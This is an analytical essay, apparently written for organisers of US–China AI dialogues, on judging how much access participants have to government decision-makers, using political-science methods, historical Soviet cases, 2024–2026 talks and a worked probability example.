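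The third method is to trace decisions. In New Haven, Robert Dahl chose several important issues, divided each into stages and looked at who got their way at every stage. He found no single elite. In the modern version, which political scientists call process-tracing, a researcher follows an expert's advice from start to finish. According to *Studying expert influence* (Christensen, 2022), the researcher establishes what the experts wanted, whether they reached decision-makers, what they argued, how the decision-makers responded and how closely the final decision matches what the experts wanted.

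Raymond Wolfinger criticized Hunter's method for several reasons. Asking about "top leaders" assumes that the same people have power on every issue. Respondents may understand power differently from the researcher, or be wrong about who has it. The length of the list is arbitrary, and the list doesn't show whether the people on it are allies or enemies. According to Michael Aiken and Paul Mott, the critics' main point is that such studies measure opinions about power and confuse status with power.

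The method also had defenders. William Gamson, who studied 54 New England communities, argued that reputation is itself a resource because it helps a person persuade others. Reputation could easily work this way in a dialogue. If Americans treat a Chinese professor as important, officials in Beijing have more reason to ask the professor what the Americans said.

Tracing decisions also has weaknesses. The researcher has to choose which decisions to study, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that some people use their power to keep an issue from reaching a decision. The choice of method also seems to affect the results. Kent Jennings, who preferred tracing decisions, later studied Atlanta and found several competing groups where Hunter had found an elite. But when L. Vaughn Blankenship used both methods in two small communities in New York State, he mostly identified the same people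 with each.

That result is somewhat reassuring, but people in a small town see their leaders at work, whereas a foreigner who names the influential AI experts in Beijing may have met them only at conferences.

Most people who describe AI dialogue participants rely on reputation and cite a list of positions held as support. They call someone "influential" or "well connected" but seldom name a decision that the person changed. The main exception is Sheehan's work tracing the origins of two Chinese regulations, though he found several possible sources for many of the ideas in them.

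A survey of the people who receive the advice can be a better guide than reputation. Christensen describes one in which more than 2,000 Australian bureaucrats were asked whether academic research had influenced policy changes in their field. Officials may still exaggerate that influence because basing policy on knowledge sounds good, and few people know first-hand who influenced a particular decision. Nobody outside China can run such a survey of Chinese officials on AI. The best-known ranking of think tanks, the Global Go To Think Tank Index, also relies on surveys, so a high ranking cited in a biography is again only evidence of reputation.

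### Mokry's test of closeness

The political scientist Sabine Mokry has studied most systematically how much closeness to the Chinese state matters. In *The construction of China's national interest*, Mokry (2023) asked when university scholars and think tanks change how China officially describes its foreign policy aims. Her later book, *Chinese Scholars and Think Tanks' Constructions of China's National Interest* (Mokry, 2026), covers 150 official statements and about 4,000 expert publications.

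The 2023 study measured closeness by ties that leave a public record. For scholars, these were past jobs in state, party or military bodies, seats on advisory groups, state research grants, government awards, and contacts with officials, from ministry seminars to Politburo lectures. For think tanks, Mokry also checked whether they belonged to a central ministry or party body. The study left out personal relationships because they are hard to observe. Glaser and Saunders thought these were arguably the most important source of influence, so the score measures position and official contact better than it measures access.

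Mokry scored 168 professors of international relations in 21 departments, sorted them into "close" and "distant", and studied ten from each group in detail. The "distant" group includes Wang Jisi of Peking University and Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua, who are among the Chinese scholars best known abroad. Writers often credit Wang with helping to inspire the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme. Wang's reputation for influence may be inflated, or the score may be too crude. He sat on the Foreign Ministry's advisory committee for years, which is the kind of tie the score was meant to capture.

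The study's other main variable is demand for expertise, which Mokry judged from rules, research funding and leaders' speeches. Demand for think tanks rose in January 2015, when the party and government told officials to publish what they needed to know, hold seminars with think tanks and respond to their advice. Demand for university scholars fell after December 2016, when Xi gave a speech calling for tighter ideological control of universities. From that year, international studies made up a shrinking share of the topics listed by the main state fund for social science, and Mokry found that the fund's calls mentioned party ideology much more often.

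To trace ideas, Mokry broke official statements into small units recording who would do what, how strongly and about which subject, and noted when one changed. Mokry then searched the experts' Chinese publications for earlier appearances of the same change and read each one to check whether the connection was real. For example, Premier Li Keqiang spoke in March 2019 of a world facing more uncertainty. Mokry counted a 2018 article that treated uncertainty as the main feature of international politics, but rejected another 2018 article that mentioned it only in a footnote about an Australian government paper.

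This produced 36 cases of influence by scholars and 85 by think tanks.

| Closeness and demand | Share of scholars' cases | Share of think tanks' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Close, high demand | 67% | 22% |
| Close, low demand | 25% or 8% | 23% |
| Distant, high demand | 8% or 25% | 35% |
| Distant, low demand | 0% | 19% |

Two of the scholars' figures are swapped between the study's text and its tables, but either way, close scholars account for at least three quarters of the scholars' cases. Think tanks show no such pattern. Mokry had expected close institutes to do best when demand was high, but distant ones had more cases.

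These percentages are shares of all the cases found, not success rates. Demand for think tanks was high in about five of the seven years from 2013 to 2019, but only 57 percent of think tanks' cases come from the high-demand years, so by this crude count they had more cases per year when demand was low. That may be because official language changed faster in Xi's first years in office. The figures therefore don't show that higher demand gave think tanks more influence.

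### Distant institutes and close scholars

The Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies both answer to local governments and have limited ties to Beijing. Yet according to Mokry's *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (2025), they contributed to the Chinese government's growing interest in reforming the rules of the world economy. Their reports identified problems with the existing system and described how to change it, at a time when the government was asking think tanks for such work.

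Mokry codes GIIS as distant despite knowing that the Foreign Ministry named it a "key cooperator". Someone looking only for a channel into the ministry might call the institute close, so the label depends heavily on who uses it.

Wang Yiwei of Renmin University and Guo Shuyong of Shanghai are the examples of scholars close to state decision-making. Mokry says scholars like them have worked for the Foreign Ministry, the army or the party's foreign affairs office, and most sit on government advisory committees. Wang argued in 2016 that China should learn from how the United States built global influence, by offering solutions other countries could use. Guo wrote about China's growing ability to participate in global security governance. From 2021, when demand for scholars was low, Xi announced global initiatives on development, security and civilisation that fitted these arguments.

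Five years is a long gap, and many people in Beijing wanted China to propose more. Wang also wrote 105 of the 608 scholarly articles in the 2023 study, far more than anyone else, and so is likely to have said many things before the government did. Wang also has official contacts, and may have heard the idea from them before writing about it.

Some of the other links are weak too. Mokry counts a 2014 article about security in Pakistan as influence on China's official view of regional integration, because solving such conflicts is a condition for integration. Mokry also counts a 2013 article on the pressure China felt from international rules as influence under high demand, although the government did not signal that demand until 2015. The demand can't have encouraged the author to write the article, though it might have led officials to read it.

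Mokry acknowledges the study's most important limit: it measures official rhetoric, and China often acts differently from what it says. It uses only published sources, so it misses internal reports, which may contain the best advice. In the two areas studied most closely, global governance and regional policy, the experts influenced only about a quarter of the changes in official language. None of the changes on internet governance, perhaps the subject closest to AI, appeared beforehand in the experts' work.

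Mokry picked scholars and institutes that varied in location, type and subject, which is sensible for a detailed study but doesn't produce a random sample. The scholars were also all full professors of international relations, whereas a computer scientist who advises an AI regulator works in a different system, with different officials and other kinds of evidence. The study gives an organiser good reason to consider demand as well as closeness, and not to dismiss provincial institutes, but it can't be used to estimate how much more likely AI experts are to be heard if they are close to decision-makers.

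### Who sat at the official talks

Governments sometimes announce who attended official talks, which makes outsiders' judgments simpler to check. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sheehan lists the bodies represented on each side.

| Side | Bodies represented in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| China | Foreign Ministry (lead, through its North America department), MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, office of the party's foreign affairs commission |
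| United States | National Security Council, State Department, Commerce Department |

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese.

The list of attendees in Geneva includes no university, think tank or company on either side, so neither CISS nor Brookings, which had been discussing AI together since 2019, was there as an institution. But the list names organizations and only a few individuals, so it would look the same if MIIT had brought an engineer from CAICT, its think tank, to sit behind the ministry's official. Governments also rarely take professors to such meetings, even when they consult them beforehand. Absence from Geneva is therefore only weak evidence that a participant lacks access to decision-makers.

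Later in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats this as a result of the Geneva talks. The United States had already adopted this position in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, which weakens any claim to credit by members of unofficial dialogues on military AI. If those dialogues helped, it was probably by making the idea familiar in Beijing, but no public record confirms that.

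By September 2026 different officials were in charge. According to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) is misleading on its own, because the two countries had already held talks in Geneva and this was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. China's Commerce Ministry did not say who had joined the AI discussion.

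The September talks are also a small test of outsiders' forecasts. In May Sheehan correctly named He as Bessent's most logical counterpart, although He already had that role on trade. Sheehan also thought the NDRC was a logical choice to lead the Chinese delegation and the Foreign Ministry was another strong possibility, but neither had a visible leading role in September. Bessent's own forecast was worse. In May he said talks could start in four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

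During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel resembles proposals two Chinese experts published in May. Xiao Qian of CISS called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom Mokry codes as distant from the state, called for incident reporting and crisis communication. Both would pass the first step of Mokry's method, because they published the idea before it appeared in an official agreement.

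But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan 2026) reports that it was the American side that proposed an alert system at the talks before the summit. Xiao may have helped make the proposal acceptable in China, or Americans may have heard the idea from Xiao's colleagues in a dialogue. Crisis hotlines are also an old idea among nuclear powers, and officials on both sides know them well.

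Even less is public about the AI talks due in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported warm words between them and unresolved disputes over AI chips. No delegation list for the AI talks appears to be public, and it is unclear whether they took place as planned.

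One host of an unofficial dialogue, the National Committee on US-China Relations, did have visible contact with the American side. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent set out his plans for the talks in a speech on 10 November to the committee, which runs the digital economy dialogue. The speech shows that the Treasury wanted this audience to hear its position, and members may have spoken to Bessent's staff there. It doesn't show that the Treasury had asked members for advice.

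Mokry's idea of demand also applies to Washington. After the September agreement, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A well-connected American who brings home a proposal for an international ban on some AI systems will find little demand for it there, but might find much more for a proposal about how to test models.

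### Arbatov and Velikhov

Western scientists and officials had to make similar judgments about Soviet participants in Cold War dialogues. Archives and memoirs have since shown that both sceptics and enthusiasts were partly wrong.

Georgi Arbatov directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States from 1967. Americans met him often, and some saw him as a direct line to the leadership, while others dismissed him as a propagandist. He did have access to the leadership. He had worked for Yuri Andropov in the party's Central Committee, he helped write speeches for Leonid Brezhnev, and he became a full member of the committee in 1981.

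Arbatov's access did not extend to the most important military decisions. The Politburo's handwritten resolution on Afghanistan, dated 12 December 1979, became public after the Soviet Union collapsed. Together with other records, it shows that a handful of senior leaders drove the decision to invade, and that Arbatov was not among them. He criticises the invasion in his memoir, *The System* (1992). By then he had good reason to distance himself from it, but the records support his account of who made the decision.

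Soviet civilians generally knew little about their country's weapons. During the first strategic arms talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation, who were serving diplomats. An American who assumed that a Soviet diplomat, or an adviser like Arbatov, could explain a missile deployment was overestimating what such people knew.

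Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, is the better example of a participant with influence. In 1983 he became head of a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war, which many in Washington regarded as propaganda. But he also knew Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. In May 1986 the Academy agreed with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to place American seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, and the instruments were there by July. Soviet governments had resisted inspection on their territory for decades, and Velikhov could arrange this major change because Gorbachev supported him.

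*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, draws on Soviet archives and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. The contacts' effect depended heavily on whether the leader wanted to listen. Velikhov had the same foreign friends and much the same arguments in 1983 as in 1986, but the general secretary had changed in between.

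Velikhov also kept things from his foreign colleagues. His committee criticised President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space while Soviet institutes worked on their own lasers and missile defences. He knew about some of this work and could not have discussed it freely abroad. The Americans who trusted him on test monitoring were right to, but his access to secrets made him less open about other subjects.

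Arbatov and Velikhov are not typical cases. Historians study them because they were important, and hundreds of other Soviet participants left no memoirs. If most of those people had little access, outsiders may, on average, have greatly overestimated their Soviet interlocutors' access.

### The 2022 leadership forecasts

China's records are mostly closed, but outsiders can check their forecasts against the new leadership chosen every five years. Before the party congress of October 2022, many published forecasts named Wang Yang or Hu Chunhua as the next premier. Both had served as vice premier, the usual preparation for the job. The job went to Li Qiang, the Shanghai party secretary. He had never been vice premier, and many observers thought the city's chaotic lockdown that spring had damaged his chances.

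Li got the job. Wang, who was 67, left the Central Committee, and Hu, who was only 59, lost his seat on the Politburo. Forecasters had also relied on an informal rule that leaders retire if they are 68 or older at a congress. But Wang Yi joined the Politburo at 69, and General Zhang Youxia kept his seat at 72.

Some forecasts were right. Almost everyone expected Xi to stay, many expected Ding Xuexiang to rise, and some named Li Qiang. Those who named Li tended to give more weight to personal ties, such as his having been Xi's chief aide in Zhejiang province in the 2000s. The others relied too much on posts and customs.

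This should worry anyone who judges dialogue participants. Dozens of specialists had spent years studying a few dozen very senior politicians, whose careers are public, and many still misjudged who was closest to Xi. Hardly anyone has studied the relationship between a Tsinghua professor and a deputy director at the CAC, and we won't learn from a party congress whether a guess about it was right. But judging whether someone has a channel to a ministry is easier than predicting who will become premier, because it doesn't depend on one man's choice.

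### Recurring errors

Dialogue hosts want their guests to seem important, because donors are more willing to pay for a meeting with "advisers to the Chinese leadership" than for one with five professors, and senior Americans are more likely to come. Guests also gain from seeming important, because an invitation from abroad can be useful at home. Exaggerated descriptions can spread without anyone lying, as when a host hears that a scholar "advises the government" and puts it in the programme, and the next host copies it. Some participants instead play down their ties, since foreigners may trust an independent scholar more than an official one.

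Even honest participants may not know how much influence they have. Mokry cites earlier research finding that most Chinese researchers never learn what became of their advice. Chinese universities also offer payments and promotions for leaders' comments, which gives researchers another reason to exaggerate. A participant's own account is good evidence of what they sent and to whom, but much weaker evidence of what happened next.

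A claim can also look well supported because several publications repeat one source. ChinaTechNews ran a report on Bessent's November speech under its own staff's byline, but the text came from The Straits Times. It did the same with an Al Jazeera report on the September talks. Someone searching quickly could mistake these two sources for four. Mokry's dissertation, article and book likewise present one research project, so finding the same conclusion in all three doesn't confirm it. For claims about a person's influence, it helps to find out where each source got its information, because two analysts who heard from the same contact in Beijing count as one source.

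Even official pages can list outdated titles. Mokry found that the Foreign Ministry's website had an outdated list of the members of its own advisory group, and Fu Ying's CISS biography is also outdated. Founding dates can be wrong too. A writer who mistakes the plan on Zeng Yi's slide for the launch of CnAISDA will date its founding to 2024 instead of 2025. Even an error of a few months matters if someone uses it to argue that the network came before a government decision and must have influenced it.

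The easiest mistake is to assume that people who are well known abroad have influence over their own government's decisions. Foreigners can only judge the people they meet, who tend to speak English, have permission to travel and can do so easily. *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), from MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, argues that think tanks which actively support government positions increasingly dominate unofficial and semi-official meetings, and that institutes close to the party-state often carry Beijing's messages there. If so, regular attendance at these meetings may show that Beijing trusts someone to present its policy, but not that it asks for their advice on it.

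But it would be just as wrong to dismiss everyone who repeats official language as a mouthpiece. Americans who ignored Velikhov for that reason in 1983 missed a man who could soon get American instruments into Kazakhstan. Mokry argues that Chinese experts can advise on policy, repeat the official line and explain it abroad all at once. Their Chinese-language publications are often the best place to see their advisory role. Mokry excluded English-language articles from the main study, partly because earlier work had found that Chinese scholars sometimes write quite differently for foreign readers.

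## Combining the evidence: a worked assessment

An organiser who has checked a participant's posts and contacts, and allowed for the usual exaggeration, still has to turn several pages of notes into a judgment. "Well connected" is a poor one because no later event could show it was wrong. A question with a yes-or-no answer is a better starting point.

### A question with a yes-or-no answer

Professor Tang is an invented scholar of international security in Beijing. If she tried, could she get a three-page paper on AI incident reporting read in Vice Premier He Lifeng's office within a month?

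The question is limited to one office because China has four vice premiers, and a route to one of them may not lead to the others. He Lifeng suits this subject because his September meeting with the US Treasury secretary covered both trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). His staff may also want advice on the subject, because the two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents. Shortly before the agreement, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

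The organiser also has to decide what counts as "read". A reply from one of He's secretaries would count, but a receipt from a ministry's mail room would not. The time limit matters because advice about an incident quickly loses its value. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the army's Academy of Military Sciences was apparently the first to report to China's leaders, and it called the attack deliberate. The academy's analysts told Glaser and Saunders that reporting first had shaped the leaders' response. Experts at other institutes privately thought a deliberate attack made no sense but were unwilling to challenge what had become the official conclusion.

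Dialogue participants have claimed this kind of access before. In 2000, Chinese experts who took part in talks with Americans and Taiwanese told Glaser and Saunders that Vice Premier Qian Qichen read their reports. The experts had an interest in saying so, but their claim is specific enough to check.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds are another way to write a probability: the chance that the answer is yes, divided by the chance that it is no. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change those odds. It is the share of people with the sign among those for whom the answer is yes, divided by the share among those for whom it is no. The calculation is then simple:

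new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

All the numbers in Tang's case are invented. Of 1,000 scholars like her, 100 could get the paper read and 900 could not, so her starting chance is 10%. She sits on a Foreign Ministry advisory committee, as do 60 of the 100 (60%) and 180 of the 900 (20%), a ratio of 3. Of the 240 scholars with such a seat, 60 could get the paper read, so her chance rises to 25%.

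Tang also attends the ministry's closed seminars on AI. If people with real access are twice as likely to be invited as people without it, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability that Tang has real access rises to 40%.

But suppose the ministry takes its seminar guests mostly from its own committees. The seat and the invitation then reflect the same link, so the invitation adds little evidence. The right comparison is among committee members only. If the ministry invites 36 of the 60 who could get the paper read and 90 of the 180 who could not, the ratio of the invitation rates is only 1.2, and Tang's chance of being able to get it read is 29%.

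The committee seat may also be weaker evidence than it used to be. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024, but the September 2026 dialogue took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported. If the ministry is no longer a good route to He Lifeng on this subject, the ratio for the seat might fall to 1.5, which would put Tang's chance at 17%.

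| Assumption | Ratio for the seat | Ratio for the invitation | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign known | – | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Two separate signs | 3 | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Both signs reflect one ministry link | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 to 9 | 29% |
| One link, and the ministry has lost its role | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 to 9 | 17% |

Tang's biography is the same in the last three rows. An organiser disappointed by 17% might look for another title. But finding an unrelated post with a ratio of 1.5 would raise Tang's chance to only 23%. A new sign would need a ratio of about 3.3 to bring her back to 40%, and few titles are that informative. Asking whether two known titles lead to the same office, and whether that office still handles the issue, would have changed the answer more than finding another post.

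The lower ratio applies only to this question. The Foreign Ministry still has its own coordinator for AI affairs, who addressed a UN dialogue in Xi'an in August (Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*). If the organiser wanted to know whether Tang could affect what China proposes at the United Nations, the full ratio of 3 might be appropriate for the committee seat.

Some findings should lower the estimate. Suppose Tang's biography mentions written comments from central leaders, but she can't tell the organiser which leader commented or in what year. If someone with real access is half as likely to be unable to answer as someone without it, the ratio is 0.5 and her chance falls from 17% to 9%. Other findings have a ratio close to 1 and should not change the estimate, even if they look impressive. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026),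 from I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute Xue Lan leads, reports that he spoke about existential risk at an event Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. A senator looking for a well-known Chinese expert would probably have invited him whether or not a vice premier's office reads his papers.

The starting chance is the weakest number, because nobody has counted how many Chinese professors could get a paper to a vice premier. With the ratios from the last row of the table, a starting chance of 5% gives a result of 9%, and one of 20% gives 31%. The organiser should report something like "probably not, perhaps one chance in six", and add that the estimate could reasonably be half or double that. The calculation is still useful because a colleague who disagrees has to say which number is wrong, and by how much.

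### Eight participants compared

The table below uses words instead of percentages because any ratios for these eight people would be guesses. Each row covers an issue on which an organiser might want that person's help, so the rows do not form a ranking. "High" confidence means that several independent records support the judgment of access, and "low" means that one new fact could reverse it.

| Person | Position | Access | Evidence of influence | Issue, at December 2026 | Confidence | Finding that would change the rating |
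|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Founding chair of CISS; known government posts have ended | Probable in the Foreign Ministry; unknown among trade officials and regulators | None confirmed | China's approach to talks on military AI | Medium | A regular reporting channel from CISS to the ministry |
| Xue Lan | State Council counsellor; chair of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance | Formal channel for written advice; access to drafters of AI rules unknown | Chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms; his own part unknown | General advice on AI to State Council leaders | Medium | Proof that the committee still advises the ministry, or that his counsellorship has ended |
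| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua; academician | Met one Politburo member in 2025; regular contact unknown | None found | Warning leaders about loss of control | Low | A paper on AI risk that a leader's office received |
| Zeng Yi | Head of a Beijing city AI safety institute; on the same expert committee in March 2025 | Probable in the city government; unknown among national regulators | None confirmed | National rules on testing models | Low | A national regulator that uses his institute's tests |
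| Wei Kai | Works at CAICT, inside the industry ministry; exact rank unknown | Probable in the industry ministry; unknown at the internet regulator | Institute's work known; personal part unknown | Technical standards for testing | Medium | A current Chinese title showing little contact with officials |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of the International AI Safety Report; named chair of a Canadian advisory group in 2025 | Good in London, some in Ottawa, little in Washington | No specific decision traced to him | British policy on advanced AI | High | Britain gives up the report's secretariat |
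| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley; no government post known | Testified to senators in 2023; present contact unknown | None found | US legislation on AI | Low | Senate staff who confirm that they still consult him |
| Colin Kahl | Institute director at Stanford; former Pentagon official | Little in the White House; probably some among career officials and Democrats in Congress | None found | US policy on military AI talks with China | Medium | A request for advice from the Treasury or the federal task force |

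None of the eight has a publicly known mandate to speak for a government at an AI dialogue, so the table has no column for mandates. A mandate usually covers one meeting, and the organiser has to ask each time.

Xue's row has the most recent evidence. Earlier sources left it unclear whether he still chaired the expert committee, but Fudan University's July 2026 biography of Xue, a Tsinghua University dean, lists him as the committee's director. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* also calls him the chair. Both descriptions may come from his own CV, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. They make it likely that he still has the title, but don't show that the committee has met. Pekingnology dates the Capitol Hill event to May, but his own institute gives 30 April, so the newsletter is not reliable for exact dates.

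For the question about He Lifeng's office, Xue looks like the best choice among the five Chinese participants. As a State Council counsellor, Xue has a formal way to send advice upwards, and He is one of the State Council's leaders. But none of the five has a publicly documented tie to He, and the counsellors' reports may take longer than a month. Wei could be the better choice if the organiser wanted someone to check whether a proposed incident form would work for Chinese companies, since that task depends more on technical staff than on a vice premier.

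Kahl's row may put him further from state decision-making than his reputation in Beijing does. He spoke at the thirteenth round of the Brookings talks, in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes him as a former deputy secretary of defense, the second most senior post in the Pentagon, but he was an under secretary, one level lower. A Chinese official who relied on that page would overrate his old post and probably his present contacts too.

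Bengio gets the only "high" because his role in the report and Britain's support for it are both public. His standing with the Trump administration is weak, but there is some interest in his work in Washington. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) describes a seminar on the report's second edition held in February 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank there. Such a seminar can reach former officials and congressional staff, but it is weak evidence of contact with the people now in charge.

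### Rating a delegation

A dialogue needs only one person who can carry a message to the right office, so a delegation's rating should be the chance that at least one member succeeds. Averaging the members' ratings would hide a member who can.

Suppose each of ten delegates has a 17% chance of getting the paper to He's office. If their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. If all ten rely on the same deputy director in the Foreign Ministry, the figure stays close to 17%, because they all fail when that official is away or not interested. Three delegates with separate contacts would do better, at about 42%, and one person with a 60% chance would do better still. The true figure for separate contacts is somewhat lower than calculated, because a crisis in relations can close every route at once.

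The organiser should therefore count reporting routes as well as people. According to Glaser and Saunders, when several Chinese institutes attended the same seminar around 2000, experts from the host institute almost always wrote the report. They sent it up their own institute's chain without showing it to the other participants. If this is still the practice, ten people from one centre may produce a single report for a single ministry. The Brookings–CISS talks grew from more than 30 members in Dubai to more than 40 in Munich three months later, but the extra members improved the talks' access only if some of them reported to new offices.

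Agreement within a delegation can mislead in the same way. Glaser and Saunders observed that junior Chinese analysts tend to express agreement with senior colleagues in the room. If a retired ambassador says that Beijing would welcome an incident hotline and six younger scholars nod, the organiser has heard only one opinion. The younger scholars might give a different view if the organiser talks to them separately over dinner.

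Relying on one well-placed person is risky, because that person may fall ill, change jobs or lose favour. A second delegate with a different route to decision-makers is worth having even if that route is much less likely to work. It also helps to have someone who understands the message. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to act on it. A technical scientist and a former official who keep talking after they return home may achieve more than either could alone.

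The official talks in Geneva in 2024 show the risk of choosing each side's participants separately. A Brookings article calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Both delegations had excellent access to their own governments. In Brookings' podcast from Geneva, Ryan Hass called the talks "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. An organiser should compare the two guest lists before sending invitations.

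Organisers also have to weigh access against other qualities. Guest and colleagues advise them to choose people who have good connections to the groups they hope to influence and are ready to look beyond official positions. The best-connected candidate may be the least free to do that. They also point out that inviting new people creates more relationships, while inviting the same people again creates stronger ones. A sensible compromise is to keep the two or three members with the best separate routes to decision-makers and rotate the rest.

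### When to redo the assessment

Reassessing participants twice a year is reasonable for a dialogue that meets regularly, with a quick check of which posts everyone holds in the two weeks before each meeting. A longer interval would have missed major changes in 2026. As of August, CISS counted 14 rounds of its talks with Brookings, the latest in February. Since February, the two presidents have agreed to open official talks, trade officials have taken over the AI dialogue, and Washington has created a new task force. The February ratings would therefore be out of date for the next round, because the decision-makers have changed.

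The organiser should reassess a participant immediately if that person changes jobs, retires, finishes an advisory term, or disappears from public life without explanation. Changes to an office matter just as much. When another ministry takes over an issue, the organiser should recheck everyone whose access depended on the old one.

A change in demand for advice is harder to date, but Mokry argues that the signals often come months before a policy shift. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 was such a signal. Xiao counts AI safety as one of the speech's four main parts, and Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin was already citing the speech by 18 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting*, 2026). After such a speech, officials may be more willing to listen to a scholar with modest connections and a practical proposal.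 A new restriction on academics' foreign travel would be a reason to lower ratings, even for people whose posts have not changed.

The assessment for incident reporting will be most worth revisiting when the two governments name the officials who run the new US–China alert channel. Until then, nobody can say with much confidence who has access on that issue. A serious AI accident should also prompt a reassessment, since it would show whom each government actually calls.

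Organisers can put other dates in the calendar now. A new US Congress meets in January 2027, and the federal task force's report is due around the start of February. China's next party congress should follow in autumn 2027, a new State Council in March 2028, and the next US presidential term in January 2029.

A reassessment can reuse most of the original calculation. If the Foreign Ministry regained the lead on AI talks, the organiser would only need to raise the ratio for Tang's committee seat, which would take a minute. Keeping the old estimate, with its date, is also useful because the organiser can check it against what happens if Tang later tries to send the paper.
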